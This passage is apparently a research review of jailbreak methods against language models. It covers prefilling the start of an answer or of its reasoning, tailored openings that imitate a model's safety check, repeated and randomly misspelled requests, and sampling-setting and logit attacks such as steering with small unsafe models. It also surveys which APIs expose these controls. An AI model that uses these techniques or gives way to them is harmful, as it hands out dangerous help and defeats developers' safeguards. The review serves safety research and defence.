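The rate for the best single kind of prefill applies to an attacker who picks one kind and tries its five versions on each request. The rate for any prefill applies to one who tries all 115 prefills. When the second rate is much higher, different kinds of prefill broke different requests. For a fair comparison with the first rate, the researchers divided the 115 answers without a prefill into 23 groups of five and used the best group.

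### Results by model

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 tries without prefilling, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Repeating requests worked nearly as well on many other models, including most Llama 3 and 4 models and the smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. For these models, a success rate above 90% with prefilling reflects weak safety training as well as the attack.

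The results for Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models are more informative, because these models refused most reliably without a prefill. The best single kind of prefill still succeeded on more than 90% of requests for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-OSS when the researchers skipped the model's reasoning. GLM-4.7 was somewhat harder to jailbreak, at 74%. With only 179 requests, that figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the gap between GLM-4.7 and the models above 90% is probably real.

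When an attacker tried all 115 prefills, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the main exception, at 75%. The best single kind of prefill reached only 32.4% on that model, so about 43% of the requests failed with that kind but succeeded with at least one other.

Larger models weren't safer. Struppek and colleagues compared different sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen3, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, and found that prefilling succeeded about equally often across sizes in most of them. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were easier to jailbreak. They conclude that training data and alignment matter more than the number of parameters.

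That comparison used the rate for all 115 prefills, which is close to its maximum for most models. Two models could both score 99% even if one needed far more tries. The results therefore rule out size as a solution, but larger size could still help modestly. The researchers also suggest that the exception in the Qwen family may be due to its mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. This explanation is doubtful, because GPT-OSS and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 have the same kind of design.

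### Which openings work

Averaged over the six large recent models, the most successful kind of prefill imitated internal system messages and worked on 73.7% of requests. Fabricated scholarly references worked on 67.5%, and text signalling that an instruction already under way was continuing worked on 67.3%. Some kinds worked unusually well on particular models, such as switching to another language on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

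Prefills that disrupted the text mostly worked poorly, including reversed sentences, words broken up with punctuation and text full of emojis. They give the model little coherent text to continue. The researchers cleaned up the garbled outputs before judging them so that poor readability wouldn't count against an attack.

A general statement of agreement also did badly, succeeding on 19.6% of requests. When the statement named the topic of the request, the rate rose to 47.1%. Agreement is the classic form of the attack, and a researcher who tried only the general version might have judged these models fairly robust.

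Struppek and colleagues report this pattern but don't test why it occurs. A plausible explanation is that many continuations can follow a general agreement, including safe advice, a question back to the user or a refusal that starts with "but". Fewer of these read naturally after an opening that names a harmful topic and announces an answer. Prefills that imitate a reference or a system message also supply a reason or a setting in which the harmful answer would make sense.

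Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that models resist text unlike their own. This probably explains another part of the variation, but not all of it, because chat models don't normally begin their answers with system messages. The two also recommend testing any proposed defence against a range of prefills, and the gap between 19.6% and 73.7% is a good reason to do so.

### Prefilling a reasoning model

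A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its final answer, so an attacker can prefill the start of either one. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the reasoning.

When attacks succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models, the models typically produced the harmful content almost entirely in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes. They read through successful outputs and found that the reasoning was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code.

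That is the right choice for a model on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can read everything it writes. But it means the results aren't comparable with those of a study that judges only final answers, which would count many of the same outputs as refusals. A service that hides the reasoning from users would also leak less, even if its model behaved the same way.

The late refusals fit the shallow-alignment account. The final answer has its own opening, and safety training may act there even after pages of harmful reasoning. This is only an interpretation, because the study did not measure the model's token probabilities at that point.

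The other option is to close the reasoning immediately and force the start of the final answer. This worked on the older Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes better than forcing the reasoning, although the answers were often less detailed. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly kept reasoning after the marker that closes it, so the researchers don't report separate results for skipping the reasoning on these two.

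The location of the prefill matters most clearly in GPT-OSS. When the researchers forced text into its reasoning, the 120B model gave a harmful answer to only 25% of requests, even with all 115 prefills. It usually explained briefly why the request broke the rules and then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and forced the start of the final answer, at least 99% of requests succeeded on both the 120B model and the smaller GPT-OSS model. Much of the model's resistance evidently came from reasoning about the request, which an attacker who controls the format can prevent.

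Leaving the reasoning empty may make the model answer less well, so the researchers also tried a prefill written specifically for this model. They studied its responses to borderline requests from outside the test set and noticed that it usually begins with a brief safety analysis. Their prefill imitated such an analysis and approved the request. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests, and they say it took no extensive tuning.

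A similar approach worked on Qwen3-Next Thinking, with tailored text that imitated the model's reasoning about whether a request is harmful. It worked even better when the researchers also ended the reasoning early.

| Model and method | Best single kind of prefill | Any of the 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, general prefills in the reasoning | At most 25% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning left empty | 92.2% | At least 99% |
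| GPT-OSS 120B, tailored prefill | 92.2% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, general prefills in the reasoning | 32.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailored prefill | 54.8% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailored prefill and reasoning ended early | 83.8% | Not applicable |

Struppek and colleagues see real progress in these two models, and the results for general prefills in the reasoning support that view. But the same table shows that the progress is mostly against attackers who don't adapt. If a model checks each request in its reasoning, an attacker who can write the reasoning can also write the result of the check. Adapting took modest effort in both cases, although the researchers are experts and a novice might take longer to notice the pattern.

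### What the attack costs in ability

An attacker wants answers that are correct as well as compliant, so Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefilling makes a model less capable. They had GPT-5 Mini write prefills of each kind for harmless questions from MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), then compared each model's accuracy with and without them. Because mathematical reasoning takes a lot of computing time, they tested only GPT-OSS 120B, with its reasoning left empty, and the two Qwen3-Next models.

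GPT-OSS solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems without a prefill. When its reasoning was left empty, almost every kind of prefill lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. Imitated system messages lowered it by 17.4 points, the signal to continue an instruction by 33.9 and fabricated references by 37.7. Accuracy on the science questions fell less, by 14.8 points on average.

Most of that damage seems to come from the missing reasoning. The tailored prefill, which let GPT-OSS go on reasoning, lowered its accuracy by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on science. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on mathematics with most kinds of prefill, and improved slightly with a few. Their losses on mathematics came mainly from prefills that disrupted the text, which rarely worked as attacks. Both Qwen3-Next models largely kept their accuracy on the science questions, though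 some kinds of prefill lowered it.

The tailored prefill also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for GPT-OSS with empty reasoning. Many of the tailored prefill's answers reached the study's 4,096-token limit. Longer answers aren't necessarily better, but the extra length and the small loss of accuracy make the 92.2% more worrying than the 99% for GPT-OSS with empty reasoning.

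The researchers argue that many harmful requests depend on factual knowledge and need little reasoning, so an attacker may not care about the loss from skipped reasoning. That is reasonable for the requests they used, which mostly ask for general information. They acknowledge that they didn't test highly specialised or technically complex requests. They expect prefilling to work on those too, but say success rates and quality might differ. Someone with a long technical problem would lose more from skipped reasoning than a test of general questions can show.

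They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were true, since that would take sensitive expertise. They expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the same models are accurate on harmless questions. This argument is weaker for GPT-OSS without its reasoning. With the fabricated references, for instance, its accuracy on mathematics was about 58%. A judge that scores helpfulness without checking facts might give a confident but wrong answer a high score.

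All the scoring was automatic. The researchers checked some results by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which they say don't affect the overall trends. The difference between 25% and 99% for GPT-OSS is far too large for such errors to explain, but smaller differences, such as those between two similar kinds of prefill, are less certain.

The results probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers wrote tailored prefills for only two models and never forced more text after a model had begun to refuse. Lyu and colleagues' experiments, in which a few inserted tokens turned a refusal into a harmful answer, suggest that forcing more text would often work. Struppek and colleagues list this as future work, along with studying the effect of a prefill's length and combining prefilling with reworded requests.

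### Newer models

FAR.AI has since tested two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made directly, including requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. With a prefill that imitated a safety assessment and approved the request, it gave harmful answers 99.6% of the time. The same idea had worked on GPT-OSS, which is from a different developer.

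The team also tried two attacks that don't touch the answer.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What the attacker controls | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, first shared for an older DeepSeek model | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | User's message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User's message, system message and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

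Prefilling took the most time and required the most access, and it did no better than the other two methods. The comparison of times is a little unfair to prefilling, because the 15 minutes for the public jailbreak exclude the work of inventing it. Still, fixing only the weakness to prefills would have gained a developer almost nothing here, because a message anyone could send worked just as well.

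All three attacks went through DeepSeek's own API, so the attacker didn't need to host the model. According to the team, the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The published account omits how many requests the team used and who judged the answers, so its success rates are harder to assess than those of the February study.

In November, FAR.AI examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Moonshot released it through its apps and API on 23 October (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) and later published the weights on the download site Hugging Face (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot claims that the model scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody had checked the figures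 independently when Constantin wrote.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests about chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%, and the attack worked in every threat area they tested.

The Kimi test used the same short text for every request. In the February study, most prefills were new for each request, and agreement that named the topic worked more than twice as often as general agreement. A fixed text can't name the topic of each request, so the Kimi result shows that naming the topic isn't necessary if the opening suits the model well enough. A reusable opening is also easier to misuse, because once one person finds it, others can paste it in front of any answer without understanding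 why it works.

The two Kimi figures aren't directly comparable with those from February. The 99.4% is the highest rate the team reached, and a rate from one or a few tries per request would mean something different from a rate over 115 tries. The 0.3% also depends on the number of tries. If every request had a 0.3% chance of succeeding on each independent try, 115 tries would break about 29% of the requests. The true figure would probably be lower, because successes would tend to cluster on a few borderline requests. Even so, the difference between 0.3% and 99.4% is too large to come from a moderate number of extra tries.

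Together with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro results, this suggests that the leading open-weight models have become very good at refusing direct requests but hardly any better at resisting a well-chosen prefill. However, the same institute ran all three tests, and independent groups haven't yet repeated the two later ones.

Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own hardware. Metro Libre puts its size at about 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Most users will reach it through a hosting company, which decides whether they can prefill its answers. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that several hosting companies support prefilling, as does the standard software for running models on rented machines.

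Moonshot had already faced a different jailbreak in July, when the security company Mindgard used conversation to get two earlier Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard hadn't established whether the information would work in practice. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the matter internally and discussing the findings with Mindgard, and that it welcomed outside testing, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

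Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would know less about them, a precaution that prefilling can't undo. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. If those figures are right, someone who gets past K3.1 Pro's refusals has a much more capable hacking assistant than K3 was, even with that material removed.

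## What can be done with sampling settings and token probabilities?

A prefill puts the attacker's words into the answer. An attacker who controls generation can also let the model write every word and change only how it picks each token. The mildest version uses the ordinary sampling settings. An attacker who can't change those can ask the same question many times and keep the answer they want. The strongest version changes the token probabilities themselves, which takes nearly as much access as forcing specific words into the answer.

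### Changing the settings

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with one of only two tokens. One begins a refusal and has a probability of 99%, and the other begins a compliant answer and has a probability of 1%. The odds are 99 to 1, so the refusal token's logit is higher by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. Sampling divides every logit by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 halves this gap to 2.3. The odds of refusal fall to about 10 to 1, and the chance of the compliant opening rises from 1% to about 9%. In general, temperature $T$ turns odds of $r$ to 1 into odds of $r^{1/T}$ to 1.

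A real vocabulary is much larger (Llama 2's has 32,000 tokens), and a high temperature raises the probability of all the unlikely tokens at once. If the refusal token has a probability of 99%, the compliant one has 0.9%, and the last 0.1% is spread evenly over the rest, then at a temperature of 2 the refusal gets 15%, the compliant opening gets only about 1.4%, and the other tokens together get 84%. An even spread exaggerates the problem, because a real model gives some unlikely tokens more probability than others. But the example shows why raising the temperature can produce garbled text sooner than harmful text.

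Top-k and top-p sampling remove that tail of unlikely tokens, which can stop an attacker from getting a harmful answer by repeating a request. With top-p at 0.9, a refusal token with 99% probability is always chosen at its position, however many times the request is repeated. Nguyen and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 in the run where 100 plain repetitions produced harmful answers to half of the requests on Llama 2, according to their language-model judge. So wherever one of those answers departed from a refusal, the tokens ranked above the chosen one had a combined probability below 90%. The model was much less certain to refuse those requests than its perfect score on single tries suggested.

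In 2023, Huang and colleagues attacked open-weight models by giving them harmful requests at different temperatures and sampling cut-offs. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) repeated this attack on two Llama 2 chat models as a baseline for its own method. The harm score in the table is another model's rating of the answers, and higher means more harmful.

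| Attack, on AdvBench requests | Llama-2-13B: success rate | Llama-2-13B: harm score | Llama-2-70B: success rate | Llama-2-70B: harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.12 | 0.2% | 0.77 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 25.4% | 2.45 | 56.2% | 3.06 |
| Best temperature | 94.0% | 2.54 | 80.3% | 1.84 |
| Best top-k | 95.9% | 2.60 | 61.9% | 1.16 |
| Best top-p | 94.8% | 2.64 | 61.3% | 1.19 |

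The settings attack also takes less compute, at about ten runs of the model by the paper's rough count, compared with about a thousand runs and a hundred gradient computations for optimising a string.

These high success rates use the definition of success from the paper that introduced AdvBench, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as keyword matching. On the 70B model, the best top-k setting succeeded on 61.9% of the requests by this measure, but its answers had a harm score of only 1.16, compared with 0.77 for no attack. The optimised string succeeded less often on that model but produced much more harmful answers. Many of the successes from changed settings were probably rambling or evasive answers, although Zhao and colleagues don't break them down.

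According to Zhao and colleagues, Huang's team reported no successes with the attack when the model kept its system prompt. Someone running the model on their own computer can easily leave the prompt out, but changing the settings was not enough by itself.

### Asking again

Repetition needs no special access, and how much it helps depends on something that a single-try success rate doesn't reveal. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of 159 harmful requests once and got a harmful answer to 0.6% of them, which is one request. If every request had the same 0.6% chance on each independent try, a hundred tries would break about 45% of them. If instead the model always answered that one request and never any other, a hundred tries would still break only one. With $p_i$ for the chance per try on request $i$, the expected success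 rate over $n$ requests after $N$ tries is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

so what matters is how many requests have a small but real chance, and a test with one try per request can barely see those.

*Best-of-N* studies usually estimate this curve from a stock of saved answers. If a researcher has saved $M$ answers to a request and $k$ of them are harmful, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one harmful answer is

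$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

If two of 100 saved answers are harmful, a random selection of ten includes at least one of them about 19% of the time. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), this calculation is exact for the saved answers, however they were generated, but it predicts an attacker's success only if the attempts really differ from one another. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a hundred attempts give an attacker about the same chance of success as one. The differences have to come from changes to the prompt or from randomness in the model or its defences.

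Hughes and colleagues tested plain repetition on closed models by sending each request unchanged 500 times at a temperature of 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Google's optional safety filter switched off, gave no harmful answers when each request was sent once. After 500 tries, it had answered about 7% of the requests, calculated from the ratio the paper gives. Making small random changes to the spelling each time raised that to 24%. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the varied requests also succeeded more often than the plain ones, by a factor of 3.5 on one model and 22 on the other.

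Best-of-N, an attack by Hughes and colleagues, makes deliberately crude changes to a prompt. A program scrambles letters inside words, capitalizes letters at random and adds character noise, then sends the result to the model and has a classifier check the answer. It repeats this until it gets a harmful answer or has made 10,000 tries. The attack needs no log-probabilities and no access to the model beyond sending messages. People reviewed every answer that the classifier flagged, which matters because the classifier could make a mistake on any of up to 10,000 answers.

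With 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most successes came much earlier, with 100 tries per request enough for 41% on Claude and 50% on GPT-4o. The 100-try run on GPT-4o cost about $9.

### Why small changes beat plain repetition

Changing the spelling of a request on each try can work better than resending the same text, because it samples different prompts as well as different answers. Suppose that one spelling in ten has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer and the other nine have none, so the average chance is 3%. An attacker who picks a new spelling at random for each of ten tries succeeds with probability $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. An attacker who picks one spelling at random and sends it ten times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because 90% of the time that spelling never works.

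*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes the same structure more formally. When the attacker collects one answer per variant, only the average chance of success matters, and how that chance varies between variants matters only when the attacker collects several answers from each. The paper also notes that earlier tests found no efficiency gain from collecting several answers.

Real variants behave roughly like the ones in the example. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had already worked and sent each one 100 more times. At a temperature of 1, these prompts produced harmful answers between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. So a variant that works changes refusal from almost certain to likely, and whether any one attempt succeeds still depends on chance. They found no pattern linking particular changes to particular requests.

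This also explains why the full attack, which changes the text on each try, still works at a temperature of zero. Its success rate was between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) lower than at a temperature of 1. Repeating the same prompt 500 times at a temperature of zero gained almost nothing. A provider that fixed the temperature at zero would therefore remove most of the benefit of repeating an identical question, but much less of the benefit of varying it, for example with a typo.

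### The shape of the tail

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of tries in a regular way, close to a power law:

$$-\log \text{ASR}(N) = a N^{-b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. A fit to only the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

A power law is a little surprising, because if each try on a single request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ tries fail is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. The slower power-law curve appears when one averages over requests of very different difficulty. Take three requests with success chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per try. Their average success rate is about 25% after ten tries, 58% after a hundred and 88% after a thousand. Each tenfold increase in tries adds roughly 30 percentage points, because it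 makes the next-hardest request likely to succeed. Real requests do seem to vary in difficulty like this. Hughes and colleagues found that largely the same requests were hard for different models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers disagree about how far such a curve can be extrapolated. *Escaping Alignment* argues that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. Later work had reported that the growth becomes exponential at a large number of tries, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. The same happens in the toy example. Once the first two requests have been jailbroken, only the one with a 0.1% chance is left, and the remaining failures decay exponentially, as they would for any single request. Someone who fits a curve to a few hundred requests therefore learns little about the far tail, which may contain the requests that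 developers worry about most.

Anything that makes each try more likely to succeed reduces the number of tries an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues put a long series of made-up exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This alone raised the single-try success rate from 0.6% to 6.3%. Combined with the random changes, it cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A provider that monitors for misuse may well notice 6,000 garbled versions of one question, but 274 are harder to notice. When the model runs on the attacker's own machine, nobody is monitoring it.

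### Adding to the scores

Someone with access to the token scores doesn't have to wait for a lucky draw. At step $t$, let $P_t(i)$ be the model's own probability for token $i$, and let the attacker add a number $b_t(i)$ to that token's logit. The altered probability is

$$\tilde P_t(i) = \frac{P_t(i)\,e^{\,b_t(i)}}{\sum_j P_t(j)\,e^{\,b_t(j)}}$$

If $b$ is zero for every token, nothing changes. An infinitely large $b$ for one token forces that token, and an infinitely negative $b$ bans it. Every method in this area, including sampling settings and prefilling, chooses $b$ and the steps at which to apply it.

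| Method | Addition to a token's score | Where in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | $(1/T-1)$ times the token's own log-probability | Every token |
| Top-k and top-p | Nothing for the tokens kept, $-\infty$ for the rest | Every token |
| Prefilling | $+\infty$ for one chosen token at a time | The opening |
| Enforced decoding | $+\infty$ for chosen tokens | Chosen positions |
| Choosing lower-ranked tokens | $+\infty$ for one of the model's less likely options | Wherever the answer turns into a refusal |
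| Weak-to-strong steering | $\alpha$ times the gap in log-probability between a small unsafe model and a small safe one | Every token |
| Emulated disalignment | $\alpha$ times the gap in log-probability between the base model and its chat version, added to the base model | Every token |

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The scheme assumes that a model writes from left to right, but diffusion language models fill in masked text in any order. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) found them about as robust as ordinary models to existing attacks but highly vulnerable to an attack designed for them.

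Enforced decoding is the crudest of these methods. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier result in which forcing Llama 2 to begin its answer with a word of agreement succeeded on only 33% of requests. This fits the results of Struppek and colleagues, in which prefills expressing general agreement also performed poorly.

### Choosing among the model's own alternatives

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, also forced tokens, but took them from the target model's own list of candidates. The target model answers, and a second language model finds the sentence where the answer turns into a refusal. The program deletes that sentence and everything after it, then has the target model write many replacement sentences, each starting with a different lower-ranked token. A third model, trained to judge whether one text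 supports another, picks the replacement most in line with the request. The target model then continues from that sentence until it refuses again.

They tested this on 50 harmful requests and five open-weight models: Yi-34B, Vicuna-13B and three sizes of Llama 2. On average, 92% of the requests got a detailed harmful answer on the first attempt and 98% within five attempts. People spent more than 80 hours checking the answers against reference answers, so these results are more reliable than most automated scores from that year.

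The paper compares its 92% success rate, an average over the five models, with 62% for the older attack that optimises a string, which the team tested only on Llama-2-70B. On that model, the new method succeeded on 47 of 50 requests at the first attempt and the older one on 31. Within five attempts, the new method succeeded on all 50 and the older one on 46. The gain in speed is clearer, since the new method took about 230 seconds per successful request and the older one about 2,100.

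Where the program had to intervene is more informative about refusal than the success rates are. On average, 2.4 to 3.0 forced choices were enough to get a complete answer, and the models produced about 74 to 90 tokens of harmful text between interventions. Interventions were most common at the first token, as the shallow-alignment account predicts, and the later ones were spread fairly evenly over the rest of the answer.

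When the team switched off the search for later refusals, so that the program forced little more than one choice per answer, success on the first attempt fell from 47 requests to 26, or 52% of the total. Qi and colleagues got a similar 42% to 57% by giving a smaller Llama 2 model the first five to forty tokens of a harmful answer. The similar results from two different methods suggest that getting past the opening is enough for about half of the requests on these models. The other half meet some resistance later in the answer, but one or two more interventions can overcome it.

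Changing the settings alone does much worse because a successful answer can require tokens that rank too low to be sampled. For most requests, the best alternative was among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and the lowest-ranked choice in a successful answer averaged about 300th place. With the top-k of 40 that Nguyen and colleagues used, ordinary sampling could never draw a token ranked 300th, however often the attacker asked.

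Finding it takes some judgement. When the program chose sentences merely for having no negative words, the first attempt succeeded on only 14 of the 50 requests. Models can decline in many ways, and a harmful answer may itself contain negative words. This suggests that banning typical refusal words would work poorly on its own, though the program chose between whole sentences and the experiment didn't test such a ban directly.

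### Steering a large model with small ones

Removing the tendency to refuse from a large model by fine-tuning takes a lot of hardware. Doing it to a small model is cheap, and Zhao and colleagues used small models to push a large one off course. Their formula is

$$\tilde P(i) \propto P_{\text{large}}(i)\left(\frac{P_{\text{small, unsafe}}(i)}{P_{\text{small, safe}}(i)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The ratio measures the effect of removing the safety training from the small model, and the formula applies that effect to the large one. Suppose the large model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, the small safe model 99% and the small unsafe model 5%. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula multiplies the refusal token's probability by about 0.05 and the compliant token's by 95. After rescaling, the large model opens with the compliant token about 65% of the time, up from 0.1%. Later in the answer, where the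 two small models mostly agree, the ratio is close to one and the large model writes as it normally would.

The attack achieved success rates above 99% on AdvBench for all five models tested. Three of these results are weak evidence that it works, because the models already failed to refuse most of the requests without an attack (92.1% for InternLM-20B, 85.0% for Vicuna-13B and 67.7% for Baichuan2-13B). The Llama 2 results are stronger evidence, since the success rate rose from 1.3% to 99.4% for the 13B model and from 0.2% to 99.2% for the 70B model. Their harm scores rose to 3.85 and 3.90, well above any that the settings attack produced. This attack also worked with the system prompt in place.

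The large model seems to contribute its own knowledge. Answers from the steered 13B and 70B models scored higher for harm than those from the unsafe 7B model steering them (3.36), and their wording overlapped only modestly with the 7B model's answers. A higher harm score doesn't prove an answer is more accurate, so the team's claim that a small model can unlock a large model's greater abilities is plausible, but these figures don't settle it.

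The attack succeeded less often with weaker helper models. On Llama-2-70B, the success rate was 74.0% with a pruned helper of only 1.3 billion parameters and 35.7% with a plain base model as the unsafe helper, which requires no fine-tuning. Answers steered by the base model still had a harm score of 3.11. Compared with changing the sampling settings, steering with a base model succeeded less often by keyword matching but gave more harmful answers overall.

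Zhao and colleagues take their attack's success as evidence that safety training is shallow, and support this with a separate measurement. The token probabilities of safe and unsafe models differed most over the first tokens of an answer. More than half of the ten most likely tokens were the same in both, and the overlap grew as the answer got longer. The attack doesn't test the first tokens separately, because it applies its formula at every token. Switching the steering off after the first few tokens would show how much of the effect comes from them.

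They briefly trained Llama-2-13B to make 200 harmful answers less likely. This cut the success rate of attacks through sampling settings by 20 to 40 percentage points, but cut that of steering by only 5 to 10. A likely reason is that changing the settings can only redistribute the probability the model already gives to harmful text, so these attacks weaken when training lowers that probability. Steering adds an outside influence that raises the probability of harmful text, so it can offset a larger reduction.

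### Running safety training backwards

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, needed no unsafe model at all. They started from the base model and used the chat model as a guide to what to avoid. Safety training that keeps a model close to its base version can be written as

$$P_{\text{chat}} \propto P_{\text{base}}\, e^{\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reward for a safe answer. The log of the ratio between the two models therefore reveals the reward, up to a constant. Training the base model to make that reward as low as possible would give

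$$P_{\text{base}}\, e^{-\alpha r} \propto \frac{P_{\text{base}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{P_{\text{chat}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

and an attacker can sample from the right-hand side without training anything. The result is exact for whole answers. The program has to apply it one token at a time, which is an approximation.

This attack works better when the chat model has had stronger safety training, because the training widens the difference between the two models that the attack reverses. Suppose the base model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and its chat version does so 60% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, the reversed model complies about 89% of the time, up from 70% for the base model. If the developer trains the chat version until it refuses 99% of the time, the reversed model complies 99.8% of the time.

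Zhou and colleagues tested whether stronger safety training makes a reversed model more harmful by training a series of models with increasingly strong safety training and reversing each one. It did, except at the extreme end, where the reversed models tended to give brief answers and directly training a model to be harmful worked much better. At moderate strengths, the researchers were surprised to find that reversal worked better than direct training, even though it requires no further training.

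The method raised the average share of harmful answers in all four families of open-weight models tested. The share rose from 21.3% for the base model to 37.0% in the Llama 2 family, and from 27.4% to 57.6% in the Alpaca family. In the other two families it rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.8, so the paper's summary that the method doubles the harmfulness of base models is slightly exaggerated. These averages are well below the 99% of other attacks because half of the questions were harmless. Harmful answers became more common even on the harmless questions. The researchers had given the base model a system prompt telling it to be malicious, and they suggest that once an answer to a harmless question had started badly, it continued that way.

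This attack is less alarming than it sounds because the attacker needs the base model, and base models answer most harmful requests anyway. The method makes an already compliant model more harmful, which is how Zhou and colleagues present it. It still matters to developers that release both the base and chat versions of a model, because an attacker can use the chat version to make the base version more harmful.

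The two steering methods need more from a service than repetition does. The models must share a vocabulary, and emulated disalignment needs the probability of every token in it. Both requirements are easy to meet with open-weight models from one family. At the time, some closed models returned the log-probabilities of only their five most likely tokens, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether that would be enough. Zhao and colleagues thought their method would work on closed models that reveal some of their token scores, but they didn't test any.

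## Which closed APIs let a user control the output in similar ways?

Most leading closed models do not let a user write the beginning of the answer (prefilling). Anthropic offered prefilling for years but dropped it from new models in February 2026. OpenAI's chat models have never supported it. Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot do, and they also publish the weights of many of their models. Other controls are more common. Almost every provider lets developers dictate the format of an answer, and several let them change the sampling settings or read log-probabilities.

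### Continuing a message or starting a new one

Developers send a conversation to an API as a list of labelled messages. Services differ in how they handle a list that ends with an assistant message. With true prefilling, the service leaves the assistant's turn open, and the model continues from the developer's words. Other services close the turn with an end marker and open a new one. The model then treats the developer's words as its own earlier message and writes a new one.

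The difference matters a lot for jailbreaks because a true prefill sets the answer's opening tokens, where safety training has the most effect. After a closed turn, the model generates its own opening and can still refuse. The earlier turn may influence the answer as context, much as made-up exchanges helped Hughes and colleagues attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the user controls none of the new answer.

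An API that accepts a final assistant message without an error may continue that message or start a new one. A harmless way to check is to end the message partway through a word, for example "The capital of France is Par". A model that continues the message should return "is", while one that starts a new message will usually write a whole sentence. A single trial isn't conclusive, because a model that starts a new message may still complete the unfinished sentence.

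Software between the developer and the model can also turn a prefill into a finished earlier turn. After Anthropic dropped prefilling, Agno changed its framework for building AI agents to add a user message whenever a conversation with one of the newer Claude models ends with an assistant message, according to its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The request succeeds, but the model doesn't continue the prefill. A researcher who tested prefilling through such software could mistake the resulting refusals for resistance to the attack.

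### What each provider offers

The first row of the table describes Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The other rows describe the providers' APIs as documented in 2025. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI accept fewer settings than their older ones, so the other companies' current models may also accept fewer than the table shows.

| Provider | Prefilling | Sampling settings | Token bias | Log-probabilities | Schema for the answer | Forced tool call | Editable history |
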